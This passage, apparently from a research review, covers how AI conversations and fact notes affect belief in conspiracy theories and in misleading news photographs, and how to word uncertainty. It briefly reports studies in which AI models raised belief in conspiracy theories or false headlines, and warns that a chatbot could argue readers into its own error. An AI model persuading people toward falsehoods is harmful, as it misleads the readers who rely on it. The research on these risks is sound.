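The effect persisted when researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. It also persisted when the AI sent one message addressing the person's reasons instead of having a conversation. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect substantially.

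*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes a second pair of experiments, which tested conversations with an AI in the days after a shocking event, when few facts are available. One had 472 participants and followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The other had 1,042 and followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants held a conspiracy belief about the event. Each of them discussed that belief with an AI, read a list of the known facts, or talked to an AI about something else.

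| Event | Conversation compared with unrelated chat | Conversation compared with list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump | −7.0 | −5.6 |
| Killing of Kirk | −7.5 | −6.5 |

The figures are differences in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The list lowered belief by only 1.0 to 1.4 points, calculated by subtracting one column from the other. The conversation lowered belief more, but its effect was less than half as large as in the 2024 experiments.

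This can be reconciled with *Just the Facts*, where a single message was enough, because that message answered the person's own reasons, while the list was the same for everyone. The effect probably depends on whether the facts address what someone believes, and a conversation is one way to find out what that is. A note under a photograph can't respond to each reader, but it can address the inference readers are most likely to make. For the Eastbrook post, that might be that help was slow to arrive this morning.

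When little was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, the AI relied less on evidence and argument than it does with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and encouraged people to use credible sources. This is useful for breaking news because a system can explain which part of a caption has no support even when it can't yet establish what the photograph shows.

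The longer-term results are mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. The Kirk conversations had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

Conversations carry the same risk as explanations. He and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which AI models increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduced it. A chatbot that has misidentified a photograph could answer the reader's objections and leave them more convinced of the error.

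### Silence, doubt and the source picture

An inconclusive warning can still change beliefs. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT raised belief in false headlines when it was unsure about them. In He and colleagues' first experiment, the verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines. If a search settles nothing, a system that adds notes without being asked should usually add none and pass the post to an editor. Some readers may then assume that the platform has checked the post, but false alarms can easily outnumber correct warnings, and a persuasive explanation makes each false alarm worse.

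When a reader asks a system directly, it has to answer, so how it words any uncertainty matters. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often wrote first that the event was possible and then that it had no information about it. Readers may have remembered only the first part. Percentages don't seem to help much, since Warren and colleagues' participants used them in fewer than a third of their decisions. Some participants who saw explanations of the uncertainty found them confusing.

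It is probably clearer to say which fact is established and which isn't, as the good note on the Eastbrook photograph does. Calling the post "69% likely to be misleading" would leave readers unsure whether the doubt is about the photograph, the date or the flood.

Showing the source picture beside the post is a promising way to make evidence easy to check. Si and colleagues' participants had to read up to ten passages of nearly 200 words each, whereas comparing two photographs takes seconds. The newspaper's copy of the Eastbrook picture, with its date and the paper's name visible, would let readers check the main claim without leaving the page. In the Pope Francis case, readers could have compared the two children without opening a link.

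Readers won't catch every error by looking at the source picture. If the page it came from gives the wrong date, the match will make that mistake look better supported. Readers may also mistake similar pictures of two different floods for the same picture, so the system still needs an exact-match check like the one on X.

Researchers could directly test whether seeing the source picture helps people reject a wrong explanation or only makes them more confident in it. They could adapt the design of *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), an experiment on labels for AI-generated images. The experiment combines human-made and AI-generated images with true and false claims, and includes a group that sees mislabelled posts. Researchers could replace the labels with right and wrong explanations, and show the source picture to only half of the participants.
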